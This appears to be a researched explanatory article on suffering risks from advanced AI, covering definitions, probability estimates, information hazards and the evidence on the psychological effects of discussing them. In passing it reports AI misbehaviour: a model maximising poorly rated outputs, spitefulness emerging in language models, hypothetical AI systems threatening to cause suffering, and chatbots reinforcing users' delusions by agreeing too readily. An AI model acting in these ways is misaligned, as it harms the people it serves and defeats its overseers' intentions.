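# Responsible Public Communication about Suffering Risks from Advanced AI

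## What suffering risks are, and what can go wrong in talking about them

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The term belongs to a small research field that formed in the 2010s, mostly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Researchers in the field worry chiefly about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because it could give whoever or whatever controls it the power to shape the future on a very large scale. No such event has happened in human history, and s-risks are hard to discuss well largely because they are possibilities that nobody can observe.

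The usual definition of suffering risks comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies worst-case outcomes from AI. The paper defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering, which is all the suffering the future may hold, weighted by its probability and excluding whatever people cannot influence.

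That wording dates from around 2019. Before then, the organisation measured s-risks against past suffering. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, includes both versions, and the older one requires an astronomical amount of suffering, far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. (Tobias Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, the other main research group on the subject.) The older definition could make a happy civilisation seem like a catastrophe that someone ought to prevent. If the civilisation spread across a galaxy and had enough citizens, their occasional headaches might add up to more pain than Earth has ever seen, even if none of them suffered anything worse. The newer wording excludes this case because the headaches are small compared with the other suffering that the future might contain. The older version still circulates, including in a forum encyclopedia entry by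 ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, so two readers who look up the term may come away with different ideas of what it covers.

### Three ways it could happen

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about and presents its examples as informed guesses for illustration.

An incidental s-risk arises when the most efficient way to reach a goal causes a great deal of suffering as a side effect, and those pursuing the goal either ignore it or won't spend the resources to prevent it. Factory farming works like this on a far smaller scale. Customers want cheap meat, and keeping animals in poor conditions lowers its price. A future economy might run on vast numbers of artificial minds that can suffer, whose owners never checked whether they could. Philosophers still dispute whether an artificial mind could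 suffer at all.

Agential s-risks come from an intent to cause harm. The clearest example is a dictator who hates some group of people and uses technology to make his regime permanent. The intent can also be strategic, as when one side in a conflict threatens great harm only to make the other side yield.

A natural s-risk is one that no agent causes, such as hunger and disease among wild animals on a great many planets. Baumann finds this kind the least worrying, because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If people carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk.

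AI is mostly relevant to the incidental and agential kinds. Developers can copy software far faster than anyone can train human workers, and an AI system with fixed goals would have reason to keep them, so an early mistake could last. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also describes a "near miss". Most goals an AI might acquire by accident have nothing to do with suffering, but if developers train a system to care about suffering, a small error could reverse that concern. In a low-stakes case at OpenAI, a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly, when its developers had meant to minimise them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now gives most weight to scenarios in which an AI creates suffering deliberately, and the center's researchers study how traits such as spitefulness emerge in language models.

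### Why extinction is a different outcome

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity will die out. An s-risk requires a future with a great many sentient beings, human or not. The two can coincide, for instance if an AI system outlived humanity and created minds that suffer. But neither implies the other, because humanity could die out and leave no sentient beings to suffer, or survive into a future with suffering on a vast scale.

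"Existential risk" is more easily confused with s-risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002 to cover anything that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what one counts as humanity's potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals, to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity would arguably have kept its potential. Yet 10^25 is more than a quadrillion times the present human population, and the Center counts the event as an s-risk.

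The distinction matters in public writing because readers who hear only that some outcomes are "worse than extinction" may infer that people concerned with s-risks would prefer extinction. The Center's own essay urges cooperation with people working to prevent extinction.

### What researchers say about the odds

Published estimates compare the likelihood of s-risks with that of human extinction. The best known is in *'S-risks'*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. In it, Hilton (2022) guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, likewise judges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

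By contrast, Daniel (2017) said in *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston, that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Part of this difference is probably a matter of definition. Daniel measured s-risks against all the suffering in Earth's past, and a very large future population could exceed that amount without the future being bad overall. 80,000 Hours also thinks some future suffering is very likely, perhaps on a scale far beyond Earth's past, but reserves its low estimate for futures so bad that extinction would be preferable. A writer who combines 80,000 Hours' more alarming definition with Daniel's higher odds will mislead readers even if every statement is true.

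One reason to expect low odds is that there is no direct evidence of anything like an s-risk, and another is that most intelligent agents want things other than suffering. However, technology increases the harm a careless or hostile actor can do, and slavery and factory farming show that people will tolerate suffering that is convenient to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds an argument from the number of possible routes. If there are *n* independent routes to an s-risk, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, ten routes at one per cent each give a little under ten per cent, but ten routes at one in a million each give only about one in a hundred thousand. The argument shows that one shouldn't dismiss the total risk just because each route sounds far-fetched, but *p* has to be estimated separately.

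Nobody can reliably calculate the probability of s-risks, because there are no past cases from which to derive a rate and forecasters get no feedback on guesses about the distant future. Baumann points out that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and suspects that people may have thought of only a small fraction of s-risks. 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on the subject. The definition is also unsettled. In the forum thread *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, someone who had done research on reducing s-risks admitted to still lacking a perfectly clear definition. Any precise percentage in a headline or video is therefore somebody's personal judgment, and readers should be told who made it.

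### Who speaks, and to whom

Most public material on s-risks comes from a few organisations and reaches people already close to the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, and the recent ones are mainly technical papers and posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours, which writes for people choosing a career, now places s-risks among its "emerging priorities". Arguments between forum writers can be found with any search engine.

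Some of this material reaches a general audience. Baumann has explained s-risks on Sentientism's podcast and YouTube channel, in *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, and gives away a book on the subject. Hilton's profile is also available as a nine-minute audio narration, and a recording of Daniel's talk is online. A listener can first encounter the idea alone, without the context a conference audience shares and with nobody to ask, so writers can't assume that their audience is only colleagues.

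### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) later named the general problem, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious examples are technical, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but Bostrom's typology also covers harms that involve no enemy or weapon. In a psychological reaction hazard, information lowers someone's well-being by causing sadness, disappointment or some other mental effect. An evocation hazard arises from how information is presented, because a vivid description can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

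Bostrom's typology applies to s-risks with one adjustment. It covers only harms from true information, and nobody knows whether any given s-risk scenario will happen. But it is true that serious people consider such futures possible, and that fact alone can frighten a reader. Writers can use the typology to identify possible harms, but Bostrom does not try to measure how common they are. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because secrecy makes an idea more alluring.

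For anyone writing about s-risks, four harms deserve separate attention.

The most direct harm is distress in readers. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that people who try to avert terrible futures must regularly contemplate vast suffering, which is often demotivating and may lead to depression. Those people chose the work, but casual readers did not. The extreme case is the "basilisk", an idea said to harm people merely because they have learned of it, though readers can be distressed without any such idea. Anyone this subject leaves in crisis can call a local emergency number or crisis line, such as 988 in the United States and Canada or Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

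Some readers might instead draw violent conclusions. This would be what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, in which a true statement combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge and leads someone in a bad direction. His example is a man who obeys everything in a certain scripture and learns, correctly, that it commands him to drink sea water. Likewise, someone who believes that reducing suffering overrides every other duty, and who is certain that the future will be terrible, may take a careful account of s-risks as a licence to hurt people. The field's own 2019 guidelines for writers address this danger. Bostrom notes that when the hazard comes from partial information, the best remedy may be to provide more. Here that would include how uncertain the forecasts are and why even people who put suffering first have strong reasons to cooperate with others.

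A speaker who loses credibility also harms the subject. Bostrom notes that some topics attract cranks, and important work goes undone because able researchers stay away for fear of looking like one. Daniel conceded in 2017 that s-risks might strike people as "just too weird" to win support, but answered that warnings about superintelligent AI had met the same ridicule ten years earlier. That is a fair reply, but the later change of opinion about AI shows only that a strange idea can earn a hearing. An exaggerated claim about s-risks would still lose that hearing.

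The last harm is that people may judge the odds too high or too low. People treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are, so Baumann sketches many scenarios briefly and dwells on none. Daniel opened a talk with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, then told the audience that such a scene was virtually certain never to happen. The story makes the idea easy to grasp, but people will remember it after they have forgotten the disclaimer. Numbers can mislead too. Bostrom cites an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated how many African countries there are; those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. A made-up probability may influence readers' estimates in the same way. Readers can also guess too low, because most people avoid thinking about horrible possibilities and find unprecedented events hard to imagine.

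These harms suggest a possible standard for public messages, though not an established norm. Readers should come away understanding that s-risks are possible, that researchers who study them mostly think the worst cases are much less likely than extinction, and that nobody has a reliable figure. They also need an effective response that they can carry out, which is hard to offer. Baumann suggests joining the discussion, taking up research, working in AI policy or donating, and 80,000 Hours wants people to understand the area well before they attempt anything ambitious. Someone with no plans to change career might do better with aims that are worthwhile anyway, such as supporting international cooperation, which 80,000 Hours lists among the broad ways to reduce s-risks. Finally, the message should do little avoidable harm. Some sadness is a reasonable reaction to this subject, but writers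 can prevent needless distress by cutting a lurid scene or stating the odds next to the scenario.

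## Whether to speak at all: the case for openness and the case for restraint

A writer who states the odds fairly and leaves out lurid scenes still has to ask whether the public needs the piece at all. People who want to prevent s-risks can reasonably disagree about this, partly because their values differ. But much of the disagreement depends on factual claims that researchers have tested in other fields, such as the claim that frightening news makes people panic.

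### The case for openness

People can't join a field they have never heard of, and so few people work on s-risks that one capable newcomer makes a visible difference. 80,000 Hours lists encouraging others to work on the subject as one of the field's two main activities, alongside research. But it knows of fewer high-impact openings here than in its top-priority areas, and a field this small could not train or employ thousands of enthusiasts at once. Neglect is therefore a good reason to approach people who might do the work, such as students of AI safety or game theory, but a weaker reason to make a video for millions of people, most of whom will never be in a position to help.

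Prevention may also require laws and international agreements, and politicians are unlikely to act on a danger that nobody mentions to them. The most useful evidence on how such warnings fare comes from *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), for which Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 44 experts about biological events, such as a severe pandemic, that could alter the course of civilisation. They then interviewed 20 people who had helped bring nuclear winter, bioterrorism or climate change to public attention. The second group judged their own campaigns from memory, and nobody measured how audiences reacted, so their advice is only experienced opinion.

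Nuclear winter is a clear case of a warning that reached people in power. In 1983 the astrophysicist Carl Sagan and other scientists calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the planet. Five years later the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that the idea had influenced his decisions on nuclear weapons. But the scientists had an advantage that s-risk researchers lack, because a large disarmament movement was already making a specific demand that the superpowers stop testing and building the weapons. Bioterrorism specialists had a harder time. One struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff until September 2001, and another thought that the anthrax letters posted that autumn had raised more awareness than his own efforts. S-risk researchers have no such event to point to, and they will probably get furthest with policymakers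 when they request something specific, such as funding for research on how AI systems behave when they bargain with or threaten one another.

A different argument rests on fairness. If a few companies and governments make choices about AI that could shape everyone's future, then everyone has some claim to know what might go wrong. Nuclear winter illustrates this too. Many countries assumed that a war between the superpowers would ruin only the superpowers, until scientists showed that the cooling would reach them as well. One person interviewed by Schoch-Spana and colleagues remembered a chill going through the delegates at a United Nations presentation in 1989. Delegates who didn't know about the danger couldn't have defended their countries' interest in avoiding it. Still, accurate, publicly available material largely meets the public's claim, and such material on s-risks already exists.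 The claim is much stronger against someone who holds information that nobody else has. A company that caught its own AI system threatening to cause suffering would have a duty to tell the public.

Fiction, such as the *Black Mirror* episode Daniel used in his talk, has shown people some of these scenarios without any estimate of how likely they are. A sober explanation may well help viewers who came away worried, though it is hard to say how many did. But sending one to everyone will also introduce the idea to people who never saw the programme. Such explanations do the most good where worried people look for them, for instance in search results or in a reply to someone who has asked.

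Secrecy can also cause harm. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes how, during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility company's representatives hid its seriousness, even from government officials, to limit "panic and concern". The US Army promised that none of the chemical weapons it was destroying would escape into the environment. Some mustard gas and sarin did, and researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. If a serious leak occurred, people might ignore a warning that could save them.

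In both cases an institution concealed a present danger from people who lived near it. A blogger who decides not to write about s-risks conceals nothing, so this argument doesn't oblige anyone to publicise the subject. It does count against researchers who quietly remove old papers, or forum moderators who forbid a topic and won't explain why.

### Whether frightening news makes people panic

Clarke thinks officials keep such secrets because they assume, mostly wrongly, that the public will panic. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes panic as extreme and groundless fear from panic as flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave small children behind. Flight of that kind is very rare. Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, whose researchers have carried out nearly 700 field studies, and told Clarke that these had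 turned up only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

Two radio programmes are the closest precedents for an alarming story that reaches strangers at home. In 1938 American listeners heard a drama that presented a Martian invasion as news, and an influential book published two years later described people fleeing in terror. Quarantelli points out that only about 12 per cent of the audience believed the story at all, and that the book based its accounts of flight on sensational newspaper reports. Decades later a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media reported widespread panic. Sociologists who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

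The belief that frightening messages cause panic persists even among professionals. Several experts in the Johns Hopkins study worried about causing panic, and one wanted messages that would not raise fear "to the level of chaos".

Clarke accepts that panic sometimes occurs, as in stampedes at football matches and individual panic attacks. A more serious problem with applying this research to s-risks is that it mostly concerns what people do in the minutes and hours after an alarm. Quarantelli notes that people flee when they think they can escape, and that miners trapped by a collapse don't panic because they see no way out. Nobody can run from a future that may be centuries away, so a reader frightened by s-risks is more likely to lie awake at night. Clarke, recommending John Hersey's book on Hiroshima, remarks that resignation and depression were more common there than panic. Fear of mass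 panic is therefore a poor reason for silence, but people can also suffer quietly and for a long time, and some readers of s-risk material report that they have.

### Bad news that people can do little about

The argument for restraint is stronger when it concerns that quieter kind of harm. Most readers can do little about s-risks, so an article may only give them a new worry. Medical researchers have tested a similar concern. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. In the early 2000s doctors had no treatment to offer healthy carriers, and expert guidance discouraged testing them, largely because of how they might take the news. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts et al., 2009) reports what happened when the REVEAL trial gave people their results anyway.

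The researchers recruited adults in Boston, Cleveland and New York who had a parent with the disease. A genetic counsellor led a 90-minute group session on the test and its limits, then met each volunteer individually for the blood draw. The researchers randomly assigned 111 people to learn their genotype and 51 to receive a risk estimate without it. Everyone answered questionnaires after six weeks, six months and a year. The table gives the average scores over that year, and higher scores are worse.

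| Measure | Scale | Told their genotype | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0–63 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression | 0–60 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test | 0–75 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For anxiety and depression, the researchers could also rule out a gap of five points, the smallest they thought would matter to a patient.

The average includes people who received good news, so the results for the 53 who learned that they carried ε4 are more informative. Their distress about the test averaged 8.5 over the year, compared with 4.8 among people who learned that they did not carry it. At six weeks the researchers could not rule out a meaningful gap between carriers and people who had not been told their genotype. Even so, the carriers' average stayed well below 20, the level at which distress may be significant, and they were no less likely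 than non-carriers to say that they would take the test again. Withholding the result also had drawbacks, since some people in the group that received no genotype resented it, and 16 per cent of that group withdrew from the study, compared with 5 per cent of those who learned theirs.

Later work mostly agrees. Wood, Langbaum and colleagues (2026), in *CONNECT4 APOE*, followed 598 adults aged 60 to 75 who learned their genotype from a counsellor by telephone or video call. Average distress about Alzheimer's rose by no more than about one point on a 40-point scale at any check over six months, although the trial had no uninformed group for comparison. Individual reactions varied, though. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, includes interviews with 17 carriers, of whom four felt relieved because they had feared worse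 and six had become more worried. Another review, *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, reports that learning one's genotype can worsen people's view of their own memory and their scores on memory tests.

These volunteers differ from strangers online. They had asked for the information, and they could leave before they received it. Of the 301 people who took part in an introductory telephone interview, nearly half had left by the time the researchers assigned anyone to a group, only nine of them because the researchers excluded them. The researchers also turned away anyone with a high score for anxiety or depression, which matters because people who were more anxious or depressed at the start also scored worse afterwards. Someone who comes across an s-risk video online has had no screening or preparation, and has no counsellor to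 ring the next day.

Green and colleagues warned that results might differ without counselling, and there are signs that they do. In *Now is the time*, Uhlmann, Chan and Goldman (2026) judge that telling people their genotype is relatively safe when counselling comes before and after, but they note that some people who learned it alone from home test kits have reported depression and anxiety. The paper does not report how common this is, and people who had a bad experience may be more likely to describe it in public.

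In other respects, s-risks may be easier to hear about. A genotype is a fact about the reader's own body and comes with a fairly well-established probability of disease, whereas the worst s-risks are remote, and researchers mostly think they are very unlikely. But for some people, the lack of a reliable probability may make s-risks harder to bear. The Alzheimer's research doesn't show which effect is larger.

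Audience size also matters, because a trial of REVEAL's size cannot rule out a harm that is rare for each reader but would affect many people in a large audience. Among the 111 people who learned their genotype in REVEAL, ten later had scores that prompted a safety check, and none of them blamed the result. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no cases among 111 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 111, or 2.7 per cent, which would be 2,700 people in an audience of 100,000. The real figure for s-risk material could be far lower, or higher among vulnerable readers.

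Feeling powerless can also make people lose interest. The Johns Hopkins interviewees said repeatedly that audiences stop listening to warnings that come without solutions. One summed up good practice as "hurt 'em and heal 'em", meaning describe the danger and then the steps that reduce it. Even reassuring information can weaken the will to act. *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants* covers 199 healthy adults who had brain scans for a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Six months after learning their results, they showed no psychological harm, but they were less motivated to adopt healthier habits, whether the scan was worrying or reassuring. Informing readers may therefore not be enough to move them to action.

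### Low odds, strange ideas and limited attention

The low probability of the worst s-risks is not, by itself, a very good reason to say nothing about them. People discuss unlikely disasters such as asteroid impacts all the time, and a reader who learns that the odds are low may be relieved. But low odds do change the balance for an individual reader, because the benefit of knowing about a remote risk is tiny, while any distress is immediate. One of the Johns Hopkins experts made a similar point about an engineered germ that kills everybody, which the expert thought was possible but "probably not" a good use of anyone's time when there were plenty of real biological threats.

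Strange ideas can damage a speaker's credibility. Some experts thought that even the phrase "global catastrophic biological risk" would make listeners roll their eyes. The nuclear winter scientists had better evidence than s-risk researchers can hope for, and they still ran into trouble. Sagan presented the theory in a popular magazine before the peer-reviewed paper appeared. The main studies assumed very large wars, of 5,000 and 10,000 megatons, and critics called the choice manipulative. One interviewee felt that having Sagan as the public face "automatically made people suspect it" of being political. Two other scientists then argued for a milder "nuclear autumn", and their dispute made the whole theory look shakier than it was. Yet the idea was strange from the beginning and still reached the United Nations. Haste and extreme assumptions seem to have done much of the damage, and a writer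 on s-risks can avoid both. Some audiences are also more receptive, and the experts considered national security officials unusually willing to think about worst cases.

The remaining worry is that discussing s-risks takes attention from harms that AI is causing now. Schoch-Spana and colleagues heard a version of this worry from people who work on global health. One said that people in poorer countries were indifferent to an organisation's interest in pandemics when "our kids are dying from infectious diseases". Critics of American spending on biodefence complained that it diverted money from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The experts most often advised emphasising measures that help with both kinds of problem, such as better disease surveillance. One strongly disagreed, arguing that a catastrophe presented as routine would never get funding.

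For AI, the equivalent might be better monitoring of systems that already negotiate or act for people, which could catch ordinary fraud as well as dangerous threats. Whether attention is so limited is an empirical question, and researchers have run an experiment on it using messages about human extinction. The objection has little force against a technical paper, which takes no space from coverage of job losses or scams, but it has more against a newspaper feature or a campaign.

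### A procedure for deciding

Overall, this evidence favours keeping accurate material on s-risks where anyone can find it. It gives much less support to raising the subject with people who haven't asked about it. A proposed way to apply this distinction to a single piece of writing, film or speech is for its author to answer four questions before drafting.

1. What does the piece add? A new finding would count, and so would a correction to a claim that is already spreading or an explanation clearer than the existing ones. Another dramatisation of a familiar scenario would not.
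2. Who needs it? The author should be able to name the readers and say why they lack the information now. "Everyone" is seldom a good answer, because the public's stake in AI doesn't mean that every member of the public needs every scenario.
3. What can those readers do with it? One Johns Hopkins expert preferred even a bad solution to none, as a way to start the discussion. The action can be modest. For someone who is already frightened, learning that the odds are low and then stopping is a perfectly good result.
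4. Would a narrower audience serve? If a seminar, a specialist forum or a private reply would reach nearly everyone who can use the piece, the author should choose that. A wider release adds few useful readers and many who have had no preparation.

A researcher with a new method for stopping AI systems from carrying out threats would have good answers to the first three questions, and would probably choose a technical paper in answer to the fourth. Someone planning a gripping film about digital minds in torment will have trouble with the first and third. A plain web page for worried people who search for the topic does well on all four, even though it is public, because its readers have already met the idea. A journalist who learns that an AI company is hiding evidence of its own systems carrying out threats should publish, because the public can't look that information up and can demand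 that the company fix the problem.

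## Who has been harmed, and how strong the evidence is

An author who answers those four questions still has to guess how much distress a piece will cause, because nobody has measured that for s-risks. The weakest evidence available is a few forum posts by frightened readers. The strongest is also the least related to s-risks. It comes from studies that asked thousands of people about climate change and checked their mental health years later.

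### Reports from distressed readers

The only direct evidence comes from readers' own accounts. On LessWrong, an anonymous reader described more than a month of preoccupation with s-risks and severe disruption to everyday life. Researchers in the field mostly write about vast future populations, but this reader feared being one of the victims. The reader hoped the odds were very low but was still afraid, and also brought up suicide. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can talk to someone now by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

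A plea on the Effective Altruism Forum concerns human extinction, not s-risks, but follows a similar course. The writer worried about losing a job to AI, looked for information, and was soon spending every spare moment on forecasts of when AI might kill everyone. Friends and family thought the fear ridiculous. The writer found it hard to save money or make other long-term plans, and also admitted to being prone to existential anxiety and to fixating on particular subjects. Reports of nightmares about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people, are evidence of the same kind.

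There is no good reason to doubt these accounts. They show that some people suffer serious distress, sometimes for weeks, after learning about AI catastrophe, but they can't show much more. The LessWrong reader did not name the article or video that started the distress, so nobody can tell whether a calmer version would have done less harm. Someone inclined to fixate might also have fixated on a different danger if they hadn't learned about this one.

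These reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who came across the same material. Twenty distressed posts would imply a harm rate of 2 per cent if 1,000 people had read about s-risks, and 0.002 per cent if a million had. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The posts leave out readers who were unaffected, which makes the subject look more dangerous than it is, but they also leave out people too ashamed or too ill to write, which makes it look safer. To calculate a rate, a researcher would have to count the readers first and then ask them all the same questions.

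Vulnerable people may also seek the material out. People prone to worry tend to notice threats early and read a lot about them, often for reassurance. The Effective Altruism Forum writer spent about a month looking for a moderate expert consensus and found experts who contradicted one another, which left more to check. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, told 80,000 Hours that constantly checking stressful news is a way of coping that keeps people from getting used to the threat. Where this happens, heavy readers will be more distressed than light readers even if the reading does no harm. If it does harm, the most susceptible people will be reading the most.

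### People who do the work

If thinking about catastrophe affects anyone, it should affect AI safety researchers, who do it for work. Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and related causes, and Greenberg discussed the results with Rodriguez (2026) in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, and most were 25 to 45 years old.

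Very few respondents seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. But the median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list, and 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. The most common complaints were trouble switching off after work (68 per cent), impostor syndrome (60 per cent) and burnout (59 per cent), which are all common in other demanding jobs. Guilt (56 per cent) and worry about the work (54 per cent) could come from the subject matter or from the job. According to a forum summary of the results, only 22 per cent chose fear of death, the item closest to the subject matter.

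The survey had no comparison group. In a forum discussion of the results, a participant tried to provide one by asking a chatbot to find figures for early-career academics.

| Difficulty | People in the survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently |
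| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely, during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health |

The figures for academics come from several studies that asked different questions, so small differences are not meaningful. The safest reading is that people in an ordinary high-pressure career report problems of roughly the same size. Another participant objected that academia is notorious for poor mental health, low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. But much of the work in AI safety is insecure too. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research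 fellowships in 2026, many lasting a few months. Having to reapply constantly may explain much of the strain.

Selection could bias the survey in either direction. People who couldn't bear the subject may have left the field before it took place, while people who were struggling had more reason to answer questions about psychological difficulties.

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety gives six disguised examples in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*. Two of the people described suffer mainly from the prospect of powerful AI itself. One was already anxious before she became interested in the subject, and the other has come to find exercise and saving money meaningless. The rest struggle with isolation, overwork, failed job applications or colleagues who dismiss the risk. S-risks don't come up in any of the examples. The therapist chose them to illustrate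 a range of problems, so they don't show how common each problem is.

### AI anxiety among the public

Therapists outside the field have begun to describe similar worries. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects several of their statements. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients with no connection to the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses the term "techistential dread" for uncertainty about whether the next advance will help people or hurt them. These accounts are good evidence that some clients bring the worry to therapy, but they don't show how many clients have it or how many of those fear a catastrophe.

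Psychiatrists saw something similar with climate change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites a 2020 finding that 57 per cent of child and adolescent psychiatrists in England were seeing patients distressed by the climate crisis. That figure is a share of psychiatrists, so a psychiatrist with one such patient counts the same as one with fifty.

Polls on AI anxiety tend to mix very different fears. In September 2026, KIRO 7 ran an article, *Survey* (2026), with a headline that one American in four was anxious about AI. The article came from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, and it groups worries about job security, privacy and climate change with existential dread and annoyance at customer-service chatbots.

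The distinction between these fears matters to writers on s-risks because leaving out a description of a worst-case future won't reassure someone who is afraid of unemployment. But the usual research questionnaire, the AI Anxiety Scale, isn't designed to separate that person from someone who fears extinction. *Impact of Hospital Hierarchy on Nurses’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* divides its 21 items into eight on learning to use AI, six on job replacement, four on wider social effects and three on humanlike machines. The sample items in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* include a fear that AI will make people dependent and a dislike of humanoid AI. No group of items is devoted to catastrophe, so a high score doesn't show that someone fears the end of humanity, let alone an s-risk.

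*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) deserves very little weight. It surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia, recruited through social media, and reported that 96 per cent had anxiety about death in connection with AI. The researchers took a general questionnaire about death, guilt, meaninglessness and similar matters, and put a phrase about recent AI development before every statement. Nobody answered it without the phrase, so the study can't show whether AI added to the fears that people already had. Almost half of the participants said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. The researchers also excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, which removed the people most likely to react badly. The paper gives three different figures for the number of participants in employment (193, 97 and 175).

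### What clinicians have published

PubMed, the main database of medical research, appears to contain no case reports of people treated for an obsession with s-risks and no studies of s-risk fears in any group of patients. A case report would be an obvious way for a psychiatrist to tell colleagues about treating such an obsession.

There is a growing literature on "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that chatbots may feed a delusion because they mirror users' language, personalise their replies and agree too readily. Nobody has yet tested this account. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, describes a man who took a psychedelic drug and then discussed his experiences at length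 with a chatbot, which recast his delusions as a spiritual awakening. These cases reveal little about the effects of reading an article about s-risks, because an article can't respond to its reader or agree with them.

Other work suggests that AI can give a delusion its content without causing the illness. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, searched Quebec court and tribunal decisions up to the end of 2025 and found 29 that involved a psychotic disorder and delusions about AI or similar technology. In 15 of them, the delusion was organised around AI. Twelve of those 15 people had been violent, compared with eight of the other 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 15 also more often lacked insight into their illness (13, against 8 of the other 14) and failed to follow treatment (9,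 against 4). Tribunals in these cases had to consider whether someone was dangerous, so the high rate of violence can't be applied to everyone with such delusions.

*Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2024) describes the nearest published case of an obsession. A 19-year-old student began to fear that he would post death threats online after he saw people insulting a celebrity on social media and forums. He repeatedly checked that his devices were off and covered them with cloth or paper. Something a person reads online can evidently become the subject of an obsession, though one case can't show that reading it caused the disorder.

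The lack of case reports about s-risks is only weak evidence that reading about them is harmless. A doctor might well record an anxiety disorder without noting what the patient was anxious about, and few patients become the subject of a paper. The idea is also obscure, so even if it badly affected one reader in a hundred, a few thousand readers would produce only a few dozen cases, which could easily go unpublished.

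### Climate anxiety as the nearest comparison

The best population data come from surveys about climate change, because it is also a vast and frightening danger that no individual can stop. The comparison is imperfect because climate change is already happening and is constantly in the news, whereas s-risks are speculative and most people have never heard of them. Climate surveys also measure people's worry about the danger whether it comes from a flood, a heatwave, or an article.

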